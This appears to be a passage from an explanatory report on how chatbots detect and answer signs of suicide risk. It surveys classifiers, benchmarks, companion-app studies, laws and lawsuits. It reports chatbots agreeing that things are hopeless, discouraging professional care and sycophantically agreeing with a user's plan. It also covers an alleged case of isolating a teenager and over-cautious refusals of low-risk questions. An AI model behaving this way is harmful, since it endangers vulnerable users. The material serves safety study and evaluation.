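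Socialbots used hand-written rules. *Edina* (Krause, Damonte and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Edinburgh's entry for the first Alexa Prize. If a message exactly matched a rule about suicide, cancer or the death of someone close, the bot directed the user to a helpline "when possible". A separate list of sensitive or offensive words triggered a firmer reply: "This kind of talk makes me uncomfortable, let's talk about something else." A distressed user whose message contained a listed word but matched no suicide rule could have got that reply instead of a helpline.

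Rules like these treat every match alike, but a person with vague thoughts of death and one with a plan for tonight need different help. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 scheme from social media research that graded posts about depression from green, for no risk, to critical. The paper reports little comparable work on chatbots.

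Dinan and colleagues also warn that a chatbot may agree with a user who hints at self-harm. "I agree with you" is harmless by itself but terrible as a reply to the bank's customer, and a guardrail that checks only the bot's words would let it through.

A more recent scale comes from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, grade each user message as no risk, early signs, suicidal thought, suicidal planning or suicidal action. Early signs, the stage when a gentle question might do the most good, was the hardest to define. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with that one, while at least five accepted each of the others.

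### What triggers a response, and what follows

Current systems often combine several checks. The table compares Edina's rules with three newer mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it examines | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edina's rules | Current message | Match with a hand-written rule | Fixed reply, with a helpline where possible |
| Ash's classifier | User's messages | A sensitive filter flags a message and a language model confirms the risk | Banner with crisis resources, then closer monitoring for up to five turns |
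| ChatGPT's model switching | Conversation | Signs of acute distress | A reasoning model takes over |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Notes on earlier conversations | A serious safety concern to which the notes are relevant | More cautious replies that calm the user, withhold details or suggest safer options |

Ash is a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage of its classifier compares embeddings and aims for high recall, so it raises many false alarms. A slower language model then removes most of them. The chatbot can keep talking while a banner shows a crisis number. This suits someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago, because they get the number without the chatbot switching to a crisis script.

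Stamatis and colleagues tested this on 20,000 real conversations. A language model flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash's classifier had caught 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 were real cases. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800, a figure that assumes all 456 were real.

The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one of the 77, the user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly.

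Most of the study's authors work for Slingshot AI. Clinicians read only conversations that the language model had flagged, so the true number of misses could be higher. In the second half of the sample, the model had to flag a conversation in at least three of four runs, instead of one, which probably excluded more of the subtle cases.

In 2025, OpenAI began to switch some conversations to different models. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to models such as GPT-5-thinking, which the company said followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

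A risk can also build up over several conversations. A user might describe despair on Monday, then ask a question on Thursday that seems harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps them or how strong the signs must be.

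In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that wrongly records suicidal thoughts could make ChatGPT withhold harmless information days later, and the user would not know why.

### Answers to questions graded by clinicians

The best-known test of single questions is by McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists graded 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them directly. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies.

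HealthDay (2025) reports that the chatbots generally handled the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well. The evidence review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk questions, such as those about national statistics, and that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Petrova (2025) describes the answers to questions between these extremes as inconsistent. The models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now old.

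Members of the same team repeated the test in March 2026 with five newer models, in the public apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the 30,000 replies they collected. The apps directly answered 4.6% of the very-high-risk questions, but the same companies' models directly answered 24.8% through the APIs. For high-risk questions, the figures were 48.4% in the apps and 80.1% through the APIs.

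The gap matters to any business that builds a chatbot on another company's model. The team tested the APIs without a system prompt, so a bot with good instructions would probably do better. But the bank can't assume that its chatbot has the same protections as the app its staff use at home.

A refusal can be more dangerous than a direct answer. Two of the questions were requests for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer to these would include a crisis line and encouragement to use it. Grok always answered them directly through the API and never in its app. The app may still have provided a link or a phone number, since the researchers counted a refusal followed by a referral as indirect. Even so, a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take "I cannot help with that" as a rejection and not read the rest. Cantor and colleagues also point out that a refusal can do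 harm.

The therapy app Ash was cautious even with very-low-risk questions. On the same 30 questions, it gave direct answers 5% of the time when the risk was very low, 27% when it was low, 18% when it was medium, and never when it was high. The rate for very-low-risk questions was perhaps so low because a therapy app has less need than a general chatbot to discuss statistics.

Even when a chatbot gives advice, the advice is often poor. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) reviews a study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice. In another study, which covered 29 chatbots, most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate information about them. An operator can easily fix these inaccuracies by storing the correct phone numbers for each country and testing them regularly.

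### Signs spread over a long conversation

In McBain's test, each question stood alone. Peart and colleagues instead tested whether models detect when small signs of distress accumulate. They wrote a conversation of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five remarks that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single remark amounted to a crisis. A user might, for example, mention sleeping badly and later mention losing their appetite.

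One version put all five remarks in the 21st message, and the other spread them out, one each in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two mental health support workers decided how strong the reply to the 21st message should be, from gently suggesting help to dealing with the person's safety before the task. Their expectations were almost the same for both versions. The table shows how often each model met these expectations, and how often it suggested any support when the remarks were spread out.

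| Model | Met standard, one message | Met standard, spread out | Suggested any support, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 scored only 3%, although it suggested some support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, because its replies were usually too weak to satisfy the support workers. The grading covered only the last reply, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor at message 11 if it didn't repeat the advice. Another Claude model did the grading and could have favoured Anthropic's models, but its grades agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 80 replies.

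Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' guidelines may explain part of the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that users would want, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on what they asked for. The experiment can't test this, but one could do so by running the same conversations on a single model with two system prompts, only one of which tells it to attend to the user's wellbeing.

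OpenAI's own results for long conversations are much better. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%, and by 39% when the signs came from separate conversations. But OpenAI's test scenarios ended in a recognisable danger, such as a request for instructions, whereas the last request in the test by Peart and colleagues was as ordinary as the first. Peart and colleagues also used an API without a system prompt, so they may have bypassed safeguards that exist only in ChatGPT.

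In a conversation about self-harm, every reply may look fine and the conversation as a whole may still fail, so the detector has to keep a running record of what the user has disclosed. Bots also tend to drift off topic in long conversations, but in that case the operator can look for a reply that breaks a rule.

### Recognising a crisis and responding badly

A bot can recognise that a user is in danger and still make things worse. Liao and colleagues had a language model play six people in crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. Half of the conversations concerned suicidal thoughts and the other half a suicide plan. Another language model recorded whether the chatbot recognised the risk and how many harmful behaviours it showed, such as agreeing that things were hopeless or discouraging the person from seeking professional care.

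| System | Recognised the risk | Five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Character.AI and Replika | 44–58% | 77–93% |

Grok detected the risk about as often as Claude did, but its replies were harmful far more often. Character.AI and Replika are companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. Their replies were often attentive and non-judgmental, but their coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general models. The companion character that played a therapist performed worst.

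The companion apps also became more harmful when the user moved from thoughts to a plan, whereas GPT-5.5 became safer. A companion that has spent 15 turns agreeing with somebody may keep agreeing when they announce a plan, but the study can't separate the effects of training, instructions and product design. The exact rates also depend on labels assigned by a language model. The six experts approved the definitions it used but didn't check the labels.

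### Rare cases and false alarms

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the fall could be from 40% to 19% or from 10% to 5%. The 91% measures compliance with OpenAI's guidelines, and many clinicians might disagree with those guidelines in a given case, since clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77%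 of replies.

As with other rare requests, most flags are likely to be false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1,500 people in a million and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

correct flags = 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false alarms = 0.005 × 998,500 = about 4,990

precision = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 4,990) = 21%

OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Whether a precision of 21% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the bot asks "Are you all right?", the 4,990 people lose a few seconds. If it sends the police to their homes, many will be frightened and some may come to harm.

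### Alerting families and emergency services

The cost-based threshold from the section on over-refusal can help here. Suppose failing to act on a real danger counts as 1,000 and showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it counts as 1. The bot should then show the helpline whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%. If a needless call to the family counts as 100, the threshold for calling is 9%, and if it counts as 500, the threshold is 33%. The flags above would justify a call at the 9% threshold but not at the 33% one.

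That comparison overstates the case for calling, however, because it treats every correct flag as an emergency. Most people who disclose suicidal thoughts are not about to act on them. If one in 20 of the correctly flagged people were in immediate danger, the probability that a given flag indicated an emergency would drop to about 1%.

The case for alerting somebody is that a person in crisis may ignore a phone number. A friend can come round, stay the night and make sure they see a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. Many parents would expect a call if their child were in crisis. OpenAI's plans, as Axios described them in September 2025, included easier access to emergency services and letting users name trusted contacts. Having the user choose the contact in advance avoids much of the objection about consent, though the people most at risk may have nobody to name.

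Opponents worry that the person contacted may be a family member who is causing the distress. For someone living with an abusive partner, a message about what they told a chatbot could be dangerous. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them. Peart and colleagues cite research in which women withdrew from further help after their doctors gave dismissive or judgmental responses about domestic abuse. An unwanted visit from the police might have a similar effect.

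Privacy is a concern even if the system never alerts anyone, because the provider has to analyse intimate conversations and may keep notes on them. Dinan and colleagues describe a research project on predicting suicide risk in which the organisers kept all the data in a secure system to protect privacy. A commercial service that applies similar analysis to millions of conversations would need to be at least as careful.

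Better prediction may not settle the argument either. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. If trained staff who met these people could not identify the danger, a chatbot is unlikely to do so reliably from text. This is a reason for chatbots to offer support freely even when the risk seems low, and to involve other people only when a user explicitly states an immediate danger.

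### Companion-chatbot laws

California's Senate Bill No. 243 (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2025), requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols. Under *Business and Professions Code § 22602* (California Legislature, 2025), an operator must not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, according to a California Legislature analysis.

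From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22603* (2025) also requires a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of referrals and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill.

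The number of referrals is a weak measure of safety. An operator could report a very high number by showing a hotline to users who merely mention *Hamlet*, and the count leaves out people in danger who got no referral. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but amendments replaced these with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. The bill lost some support as a result.

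New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Peart and colleagues object that both states' laws cover only what users express, so an operator could comply and still miss distress that emerges gradually. The laws also contain little about tone, so a flat refusal followed by a phone number might well satisfy the duty to refer.

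Unlike the licensing laws that restrict AI therapy, these rules apply to companion bots that don't claim to treat anyone. The bank's chatbot probably isn't a companion under either law, so its designers have to decide for themselves what to do about the customer with the loan.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

Families and states have sued several companies, and most of the claims below are allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his loved ones when he described his mental health problems.

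In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. It alleged that Character.AI had preyed on children and led them to self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies to urge stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state claims that OpenAI concealed serious risks, including that ChatGPT offered instructions to children considering suicide (Newsday, 2026).

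OpenAI replied that it has a more protective version for minors, parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). When the tool is unsure of a user's age, the user gets the protective version. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a wider investigation, and OpenAI said it was cooperating.

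Courts have decided much less than the complaints allege. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution's free speech protection covered its chatbot's output. The judge did not find that the chatbot had caused a death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families over teenagers' suicides, so no jury will decide what part the chatbots played in those cases.
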